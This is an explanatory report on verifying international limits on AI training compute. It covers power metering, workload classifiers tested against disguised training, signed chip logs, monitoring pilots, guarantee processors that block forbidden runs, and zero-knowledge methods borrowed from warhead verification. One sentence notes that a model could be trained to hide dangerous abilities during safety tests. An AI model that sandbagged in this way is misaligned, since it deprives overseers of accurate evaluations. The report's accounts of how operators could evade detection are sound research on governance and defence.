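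If inspectors can establish the total only to within 5 percent, they could miss about 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP a month, the output of 500 chips. An operator who put all of it into one hidden training run would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 58 days. With the same percentage error, an operator with a cluster of 100,000 chips could pass it in six days. Larger clusters therefore need more accurate accounting, unless the limit rises with cluster size.

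Utilisation is hard to estimate because it depends on the job and on how well engineers have tuned the software. In the 10,000-chip example, an operator that declares 40 percent but reaches 45 percent gains 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared computation a month. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need to learn how to estimate the best utilisation a given cluster can achieve. Inspectors also have to allow for operations that chips perform more than once.

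A power meter offers a separate check, since every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a cheat could add before a perfect meter showed more energy use than honest work might have required. They assumed that the declared work really ran.

The weakness of the method is that some operations use much more energy than others. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The number format made the most difference, since shorter numbers need less energy. The values in the calculation also mattered. For 16-bit numbers alone, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

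Suppose that declared 16-bit work takes up 42 percent of an A100's capacity. Inspectors have to allow 2.19 picojoules per operation, because honest work might need that much. If the declared work needs only 1.10, the cheat can use the other 1.09 for hidden 8-bit operations, which need as little as 0.51 each. The hidden work can then reach 0.42 × 1.09 / 0.51, or 0.90 of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's background power use adds another 0.26. The total of 1.16 exceeds the chip's full 16-bit capacity, but it fits into the remaining time because an A100 can run 8-bit operations twice as fast.

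This figure is an upper limit that a real cheat may not be able to reach. To see how close one could get, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of honest and cheating jobs that used the same total energy. The cheating jobs hid work equal to as much as 41 percent of the chip's capacity. Many honest training runs use about the same share of a chip's capacity.

Inspectors can lower the upper limit if they know more. Each row of the table adds one piece of knowledge to those above it. The last column applies the same shares to 10,000 H100s to show the scale, but Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and give no figure for a cluster.

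| What inspectors know besides total energy | Most work a cheat could hide, as a share of capacity | Equivalent for 10,000 H100s over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 operations |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-executing it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| That the hidden work costs at least as much energy as real language-model calculations in the tests | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
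| That the chip was in use throughout, which narrows its background power | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

Even the lowest figure leaves about three times as much unexplained work as the 5 percent error in the earlier example. It also depends on conditions that inspectors cannot yet meet. They have no practical way to read a chip's clock speed independently, and without that reading, re-execution hardly improves on the first row. But the first row overstates how much useful work a cheat could hide, because its lowest-energy hidden operations only multiply zeros. A cheat training a frontier model would probably use 16-bit numbers, which lowers the limit from 1.16 to 0.66, still far too high for a power meter to serve as the only check.

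### Recognising training from its power use

A meter may be more useful for telling what kind of work a chip is doing, which is called workload classification, than for measuring how much work it does. If an operator declares that its chips do only inference, inspectors just need to detect training. In a training step, the chip runs the model forward, works backward to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The update depends more on memory than on calculation, so the chip's power use dips briefly.

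Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Four studies have since begun to do so.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Over five rounds, they designed disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses and retrained it to recognise them.

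An operator could falsify such readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and 680 more of disguised training.

Both of these classifiers learned from labelled examples of training. In November, Kimpson tested a detector that needs no such examples (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). He used a similar probe to record 23.4 hours of current from an H200 running a small language model and other work. He fitted the detector only to declared work (inference and idle time) and had it flag anything that looked different.

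A single power meter for a whole data center would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their total power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or slow down, so the simulation used an algorithm from sonar that can follow a tone through noise as its frequency shifts.

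| Study | Signal | Result without disguise | Result with disguised training | Attempts to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2% of work classified correctly | At least 90% detection for 15 of 20 families of disguise, 43% for the hardest | New disguises over five rounds, some based on study of the classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one H200 | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detection for three disguises, 48–88% for the fourth | Four fixed disguises |
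| Kimpson | Supply current of one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | Five fixed disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data center | At least 96% of training detected within five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected within a day for the strongest disguise | Eight simulated disguises |

In both of the first two studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary inference with occasional small updates, which train only a small add-on to the model. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate for it to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that flags the dip during an update. A developer can teach a model only a limited amount with such updates, so they are a bigger problem for an agreement that forbids changes to approved models than for one that limits the largest training runs.

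Disguises also make training less efficient. The ones Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, and at the upper end a cheat would need more than three times as many chips or as much time. The strongest disguise in the data center simulation varied the amount of work in each step. It did not reduce speed, but in small-scale training the developer needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model. Cheating remains possible, but disguises make it slower and larger in scale, which leaves more for the other layers of verification to detect.

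A classifier that works on familiar jobs may fail on new ones. Kimpson used his own recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled as training all the current recorded while a model was reading prompts, which is a normal part of inference. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. Results also vary between chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier usually stayed above 90 percent accurate when trained on one data center chip and tested on another, but it often did much worse when trained on a data center chip and tested on a consumer chip, or the reverse.

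Kimpson's approach avoids part of this problem because inspectors record the declared work on the operator's own chip, but its reliability depends on those recordings. When he left out idle time, the detector raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have known that something was wrong. When the recordings contained some training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator closely while making the recordings. They could also occasionally run known training to check that the detector still responds, but this helps only if the test resembles the training a cheat would hide.

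The recordings also need to cover several days. Kimpson found that a detector fitted to about four minutes of inference flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. He compares the recordings to the template in a nuclear warhead inspection. The template is a reference item, and inspectors have to be sure it is genuine before they compare each warhead with it.

The larger the cluster, the more false alarms it would produce. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3 percent of other work for training, so in a cluster of 10,000 chips all doing inference, it would wrongly flag about 300 at any time. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours would become about 1,100 an hour if the same rate held for 10,000 separately monitored chips. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, and less than half an hour of that time was inference. Even so, inspectors could not investigate every alarm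 by hand. They would have to look for many chips raising alarms together, as would happen during a large training run.

An alarm means something different in each system. An alarm from the classifiers means that the work resembles training, whereas one from Kimpson's detector means only that the work was not on the declared list. His detector signaled an alarm almost all the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. The data center method detects a regular rhythm, so other machinery with a similar cycle can also set it off. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

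None of these studies monitored a real frontier training run. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, and the data center power traces came from a simulation. Only Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly adapted their disguises to an improving classifier. They were a small research team, whereas a government could practise for months on a copy of the inspectors' equipment.

### Logs signed by the chip

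The most detailed evidence would come from inside the chip. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only approved software. Some also offer Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip is using it and lets the chip sign a statement of what software it has loaded. More advanced chips could log the hash of each program and model, count the operations, and sign the log with a key stored in the chip. Inspectors would check the signatures and compare the logs with the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues expect that these on-chip checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

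A valid signature shows that the log came from a particular chip and that nobody changed it afterwards, but the entries could have been false when they were recorded. An operator who controls the chip's low-level software might feed the chip false values or replay an old log. A government may also suspect that a rival's manufacturer built a secret weakness into the chip.

The H100 chip already counts operations, memory accesses and data transfers, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest way to meter chip use against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and operators can reach them through the chip's software. He cites an estimate that tamper-resistant features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on equipment attached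 to existing chips.

Rahman and Tajdari assume that an operator who owns the chips cannot alter the readings, so their results depend on a similar safeguard. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, they compared the chip's power readings with those from a separate plug meter. Inspectors could make the same comparison in a data center, so that a cheating operator would have to fake chip readings that agreed with a meter it did not control.

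### The first pilots

In 2026, two companies were moving these methods from single chips to working servers. One was Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that also supplied the H200 for both current-probe studies. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published that summer, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a technique that checks a model's answers while allowing for small rounding differences. Amodo was still building the system and had no results to report.

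The startup Lucid Computing is focusing on attacks. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. Lucid plans to fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each and test claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded. The equipment would compare power readings, network measurements and signed statements from the chips with a list of declared jobs.

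The institute's own team will then try to defeat the system, for example by faking power readings, opening hidden network channels and tampering with the hardware. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides will agree before testing how to publish the results, including failures. This addresses a weakness of most of the earlier studies, in which the same people designed both the detector and the disguises. Amodo described the testbed as already operating, but Lucid described it as just starting.

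Lucid aims to estimate computation from power to within 10 percent on H100 benchmarks. In the 10,000-chip example, a 10 percent error would leave about 10^24 FLOP a month unexplained, as much as the draft treaty allows for an entire training run. Kimpson and colleagues' work on hidden compute suggests that the error could be much larger than on known benchmarks if an operator chose workloads to distort the estimate.

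Lucid says its system is not ready for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to go from two servers to 100,000 chips, and Lucid expects the hardest part to be handling so many devices and making sure workers have installed each one correctly. Outside researchers can try out equipment in a commercial data center in Sunnyvale, California, through Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, but the company does not guarantee them any AI chips. According to Lucid's summary of Amodo's review of progress across the field, the algorithms for re-execution had advanced considerably, but work on secure servers, tap installation and physical security was behind schedule, and adversarial testing of re-execution had not begun.

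## Hardware that blocks forbidden computations

The methods described so far detect violations and leave governments to respond. Engineers could also try to build chips that stop working when someone attempts a forbidden computation. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that AI agreements need this kind of prevention because a single violation could do catastrophic harm, and penalties would then come too late.

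Prevention would also work against people whom penalties do not deter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of terrorists who are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it. A government might report chips as lost and move them to a secret data center. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if the hardware itself enforced the rules, those chips would be of little use for a forbidden training run, even if inspectors never found them. Monitoring covers only what an owner has done so far, whereas a block in the hardware gives rivals some assurance about the coming months.

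### Licences and fixed sets

The simplest design is offline licensing, in which a chip works fully only while it has a valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of work. After that, the chip shuts down or slows down until its owner gets a new key. An expiring licence is more reliable than a stop command, which the owner could block because they control the chip's connections. The key can arrive by any route, so the method also works in data centers with no internet connection.

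A licence for 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 29 days at 40 percent of its top speed. If thieves took 1,000 chips just after renewal, they could still perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run. Smaller licences would reduce this risk but would need renewing more often. Owners could also save up unused operations by leaving chips idle, so regulators would need reports of how much each chip had run.

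CNAS (2024), an American think tank, notes that some companies already use hardware licences of this kind. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimates that existing AI chips could support licensing within a year through an update to their firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. The chip would have to reject firmware not signed by its maker, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory for its records. The H100 appears to meet all three conditions. An attacker with physical access might still get around the licence, for instance by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the signature, but Petrie expects this would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

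*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a sturdier version for future chips, with thousands of separate licence checks spread across each chip. An attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ansari reports that 10,000 of the circuit blocks that run these checks would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. However, a flaw in the blocks could shut down a law-abiding owner's chip, and existing chips cannot be converted.

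A chip with a valid licence will run any computation, including forbidden ones. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence unless the owner's records show that they followed the rules. Violations would still have to be detected, but the penalty would take effect automatically when the licence expired.

Grouping chips into fixed sets limits how many can work together. Each chip exchanges data at full speed only with the others in its set, and its connections outside the set are slow. Large training runs need fast connections among all their chips, so owners cannot easily combine several sets into one large cluster. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests selling chips in such sets to prevent unauthorised training abroad.

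A fixed set of chips limits the speed of training but not its total size. A set of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the restriction would be a strong barrier to a run of that size. But the same set would reach the draft treaty's much lower limit within a month. A cheater might also secretly install equipment that connects two sets.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

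A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposed device that would check what a chip is doing and could block anything that breaks the rules. The researcher David Dalrymple developed the original concept. An early memo on Yoshua Bengio's website (2024) set two requirements: bypassing the check should permanently disable the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple developed the concept further in a three-part study for ARIA, a British research agency, in April 2025.

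The device consists of a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so all data and instructions pass through it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster as the most promising place for it. Operators can replace this card without redesigning the chip. From there, the guarantee processor might also read the chip's memory.

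To check a job, the guarantee processor needs a record of what the chip is calculating. In Petrie and Aarne's preferred approach, the developer's software declares each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the calculations to verify the declarations, then compares the job with the rules. A workload classifier would be easier to build, but an owner who didn't mind being caught could keep altering a forbidden job until it passed.

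A complete record of a large job would be too big for each device to store. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes a second, or a gigabyte a second for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The devices therefore have to work with summaries, such as a running count of operations.

The enclosure protects both processors from tampering. Its walls might contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change if somebody drills through it. Sensors with a backup battery would detect the change and erase the secret keys that the device uses to sign its reports. The device could also destroy the AI chip, for example by discharging capacitors into its circuits. An agreement that only verifies past work could use a cheaper enclosure that shows signs of tampering, provided that inspectors visit. One that enforces rules needs the destructive version, because a state that openly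 leaves the agreement will not care whether inspectors find signs of tampering.

IBM and Private Machines sell security processors in enclosures with the highest American certification. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, but Petrie and Aarne think a government probably could, at an unknown cost per device. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts each for Nvidia's B200. The enclosure has to let air or liquid through to cool the chip without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools.

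Repairs are another difficulty, because technicians who can open an enclosure to replace a part can also tamper with it. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Manufacturers could seal in spare chips, but this works better for some network layouts than for others.

### Capping a training run across many chips

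A cap of 10^26 FLOP would stop a cluster of 100,000 H100s after about 29 days at 40 percent of top speed. No single chip would have done more than a hundred-thousandth of the work, so the devices have to combine their counts. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to do this without a central computer:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new identity number and sets its count to zero.
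2. As a chip works, its guarantee processor counts the operations.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a list of all the chips that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. The processor adds up its list and halts the job when the total reaches the cap.

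The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each device kept only a single total, A would add the 3,000 reported by B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a list, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data chips exchange during training.

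A developer could evade the cap by stopping just below it, saving the partly trained model, and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary data. To prevent this, the devices would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had confirmed its origin or it was at least three months old. A developer could prove the data's age with a hash published three months earlier. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would then take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.) Delaying incoming data by a few seconds might be enough to stop several clusters from training one model together, because they need to exchange results constantly.

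The scheme depends on each processor counting its own chip's operations correctly, which Petrie and Aarne assume. They suggest using the chip's built-in counters, its instructions or its power use, but the counters and power readings have the weaknesses described in the previous section. Developers might also get around the cap by training several smaller models separately, each below the cap, and combining them afterwards. The devices would detect no connection between the models. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to perform worse than a single large model, so a lower cap could partly offset this workaround.

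### Testing the design against four requirements

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want an assurance regime to be pre-emptive, flexible, privacy-preserving and multilateral. Ammann also helped design flexHEGs, so they are meant to have all four properties, but they do not fully achieve them.

The device could prevent a violation when a rule concerns the computation itself, as the cap does. It cannot reliably block misuse, because harm often depends on what somebody does with the result. A model that searches software for security holes performs the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the holes or exploit them. The device could also halt training until a model passes a safety test, but a developer might train the model to hide dangerous abilities during the test, and researchers have no dependable way to rule this out.

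Firmware updates allow the rules to change. Each version of the rules expires after a set period, such as three months, and the chip then stops working unless its owner has installed the next version. But governments could also use updates to broaden rules that were originally narrow. Dalrymple's original plan included permanent limits on what future rules could contain. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions, because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" exactly and could not correct mistakes later.

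The design protects privacy by checking the rules on the device. It could report only that a training run stayed below the cap, without giving the actual number. The original plan was for chips so secure that authorities would not need to know who owned them or where they were. Nobody can trust a new device that much, so inspectors would have to examine some of the chips, and for that they need a chip registry. (The next section discusses hidden flaws and whether rivals can trust the maker.)

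### Who holds the off switch

In a multilateral regime, the devices would accept new rules only if enough governments had signed them. If five of seven signatures are required, three governments can block a change, and any five can impose one on the other two. The majority could use this power to slow down a type of chip that only one country uses, so major powers would probably insist on a veto. But if every government had a veto, the one least worried about a risk would decide whether the rules address it.

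If the rules expire before the governments agree on an update, every chip stops. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could therefore refuse to sign, which would shut down everyone else's. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests letting a majority extend the existing rules, but among three governments, two could still coerce the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly renew the old ones for its own chips. The study proposes that governments keep their signing keys in devices that record every signature and cannot approve two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

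If the United States alone issued licences, it could switch off every licensed chip in China. Beijing has already objected to alleged remote shutdown features in Nvidia's H20. The study suggests that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that no single state could disable them. But each government could then license its own chips for any use, so the licences would restrain companies and smugglers much more than governments.

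A government could also use the off switch against its own citizens or companies. One safeguard is a permanent set of basic rights, which the study calls a baseline ruleset. It would let chips whose rules or licence had expired still run in small clusters or use models that authorities had approved as safe. But if the ruleset contained a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a correction. The study also proposes keeping the enforcement hardware out of people's phones and computers.

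The strongest reply to fears about the off switch is to leave it out and use the device only for verification. Surprisingly, this might also make an agreement more stable. In the study's model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and breaking it first is worth

W × (1 − c) × p

where W is the value of winning the race, c is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the side that cheats first will win. With W = 1.5 and c = 10 percent, cheating pays only if p is above 74 percent. When the device only verifies, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects the cheating, which keeps p close to 50 percent. If the other side's chips are locked, it may need time to free them, and p could be much higher. These values are illustrative, and with W = 2 the threshold falls to about 56 percent.

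The model weakens the case for prevention but does not settle it. Blocking is more valuable if a cheating party could do decisive harm before anyone reacted. According to the study, this is implausible at present if verification works almost in real time, because the cheating party might have only hours. Another argument for blocking is that agreements relying only on verification leave both sides with many unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could lead to a very fast race.

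Binding commitments are a possible compromise that would give neither side control of the other's chips. Each side would lock its own chips for a fixed period and promise to renew the lock well before it ran out. If one side missed a renewal, the other would have warning while the old lock was still in force.

### Older chips and what exists in late 2026

Even a perfect device would restrict only the chips that contain it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to add it to all leading chips. Chips already in use would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the whole transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Until then, governments would have to register the older chips, inspect them, and fit some with replacement network cards or enclosures. A country with its own chip factories could also leave the regime gradually by making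 chips without the device.

Petrie and Aarne propose a development project costing $10 million to $100 million. If its results were easy to fit to existing servers, operators could start using them within two to four years. As a rough guess, they think developers would ordinarily tolerate a 1 to 2 percent rise in data center costs, or 5 percent if regulations required it. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic between an H100 and its memory would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing power, but encrypting only the traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5 percent. Ansari notes that published work has not yet established how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

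Some components already exist, but the complete device is still a design.

| Component | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Hardware licences in some commercial products, and firmware protections on the H100 | Protection against physical attacks by a state |
| Guarantee processor | Open-source security processors, and a prototype that measures a chip's power use | A version that can check and block an AI chip's work |
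| Secure enclosure | Commercial enclosures for small security processors | A version that can cool an AI chip and withstand a state |
| Count across many chips | A written procedure | A trustworthy count on each chip, and tests on a large cluster |
| Updates by several governments | Updates signed by a single manufacturer, and a short sample program for several signers | Agreed signers and a safe way to handle deadlock |

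The monitoring pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing in 2026 collect evidence but do not block computations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual". In April 2026, Ansari still ranked hardware enforcement among the least mature mechanisms, and he put on-chip metering, including the flexHEG design, in his category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. By the shortest development time he cites, a programme begun in April 2026 would finish in October 2027.

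## Proving compliance without exposing secrets

Network taps, sensors and guarantee processors all have to be installed in data centers that hold commercial and military secrets. A government that intends to comply may still refuse to allow them, because the access that proves its compliance can also reveal its weaknesses to a rival.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states avoid arms control agreements because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. In their view, fear of secret cheating cannot explain why agreements are so rare, since a state could always remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side could exploit what it finds in a war or an arms race (the security requirement). If deterring cheating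 requires more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would gain from one.

Leaving out a small discount for delay, their condition for deterring secret cheating is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret work produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better off the cheating side is with the new weapon than if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of trying to build the weapon.

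Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 5, G is 30 and k is 0.5. Monitoring then needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting the work in each period. If the weapon is more decisive and G is 50, the required chance rises to 89 percent. These values are only illustrative, but they show why an agreement on a technology that could decide a conflict requires unusually close inspection. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

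### When inspections revealed too much

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would also have shown how his guards protected him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. He had good reason to worry, since the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

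Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly to hide how dangerously low its military stocks had run. Inspections would have shown France that a British promise to defend it was worth little. The naval treaties of the period avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship without permission.

Talks on the INF missile treaty show that the trade-off can ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. In the second round it proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that, like the x-rays described earlier, would not expose design details. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were mainly trying to avoid embarrassment and that inspections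 would hardly affect the balance of power. Better equipment and a change of mind about how much the secrets were worth both contributed to the treaty.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the settings, so the cases are better evidence that the trade-off can block agreements than evidence of how often it does.

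### What a data center could give away

A 1951 CIA report on disarmament proposals used "collateral" to describe what inspectors would learn beyond whether the other side was complying. A data center holds a great deal of such information, and each kind of evidence described in the earlier sections would expose a different part of it.

| Evidence inspectors might want | What else it could reveal |
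|---|---|
| Saved weights, for repeating part of a training run | The model itself, which a rival could copy and use |
| Training code and data | Research methods, unpublished discoveries and personal data |
| Requests to the model and its answers | Customers' secrets, intelligence analysis and military plans |
| Chip inventories and network layout | How much computing power a state can mobilise, and its bottlenecks |
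| Power use and outages over time | When a laboratory runs its experiments, and how reliable its equipment is |
| Access to the building | Which sites do military work, and how to attack or sabotage them |

Losing the weights would be worst, and the harm from leaking other information is harder to estimate. Daley points out that the inspected party has to consider what a rival could work out from the data today and what better AI could extract from stored records later.

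### Turning a warhead measurement into yes or no

Nuclear laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. American and Russian treaties have counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty on the warheads themselves would require inspectors to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead. Measuring the warhead's radiation could confirm this, but it would also reveal secrets of the design.

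The usual answer is an information barrier, an instrument that takes the secret measurement, analyses it automatically, and displays only yes or no. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe two ways to make the decision.

An attribute check tests for properties that a warhead should have. Russian scientists, with support from American laboratories, built a system that checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether it contained more than 2 kg, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. They demonstrated it to a joint audience at Sarov in 2009. The equipment does not have to store secret data between visits, and inspectors can test it on an unclassified sample. But the host knows the limits and therefore what would pass, so a box containing 2.1 kg of suitable plutonium might be accepted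 as a warhead.

A template check records a radiation "fingerprint" of the object and of a reference warhead, then reports whether they match. The fingerprint can be quite crude. One American system identifies weapon components from only 16 numbers (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). Template checks are harder to fool than attribute checks, but they need a genuine reference warhead. Inspectors could choose one at random from missiles on active duty, where a state would be unlikely to keep fakes. The stored fingerprint is itself secret, so somebody must then guard it.

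### A check that never measures the secret

An information barrier holds the secret data, so a hidden flaw in the barrier could leak it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this risk by letting one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts those marbles. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't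 work out that number because he never saw how many marbles were in the buckets at the start. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would have been only a one in ten chance that Bob left it for last.

Their 2014 paper in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applies this to neutrons, which pass through a warhead in a pattern that depends on its shape and materials. An inspection would go roughly as follows:

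1. In private, the host loads two sets of detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image. Each detector starts with the count that the warhead would block.
2. The inspector decides at random which set to place behind the reference warhead and which to place behind the object under test.
3. A neutron source shines through both, and each detector adds the new count to the one already there.
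4. The inspector reads the totals. If the objects match, every detector shows the count it would have reached with nothing in front of it, apart from random noise.

If that count is 1,200 and 400 neutrons get through the reference warhead at one spot, the host preloads 800. A genuine warhead brings the total to about 1,200, give or take 35. If somebody has removed metal and 520 neutrons get through, the total is 1,320, well outside the noise. The inspector never learns the 400 or the 800.

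A dishonest host could prepare a fake warhead and a negative to match it, but the inspector has an even chance of putting that negative behind the genuine reference, which exposes the trick. The inspector's confidence is 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five (Glaser 2015). The protection works only for an honest host, which is a further reason not to cheat. If the object is a fake, the totals no longer cancel out and the inspector sees part of the pattern.

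In 2016 Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested this on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood, in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Their detectors were tubes in which neutrons form visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to tamper with. An arrangement of cubes identical to the reference gave a flat result that revealed nothing about the pattern. The test clearly exposed three of the four fakes. The fourth had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and its result differed from the flat one by an amount that chance would produce about 1.3 percent of the time, so the researchers recommended a stricter test or more repetitions. They used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

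Another design puts a secret filter between the warhead and the detectors. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment in which inspectors could learn only the combined contents of the object and the filter. This still gives them an upper limit on the object's contents, but a filter containing 1 or 2 kg of plutonium would make the limit too loose to be useful.

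### Commitments and sealed clusters

Unlike a warhead, data can be copied perfectly, so theft is more damaging but exact comparison is much easier. As with the network taps described earlier, an operator can commit to its data by giving inspectors only hashes of it.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes the same kind of commitment for warhead declarations. It combines hash functions from the American and Russian standards, so neither government has to rely entirely on the other's mathematics. An AI agreement could combine American and Chinese standards in the same way. If a declaration is short, such as a number between 1 and 10,000, a rival can hash every possibility and find the match. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this.

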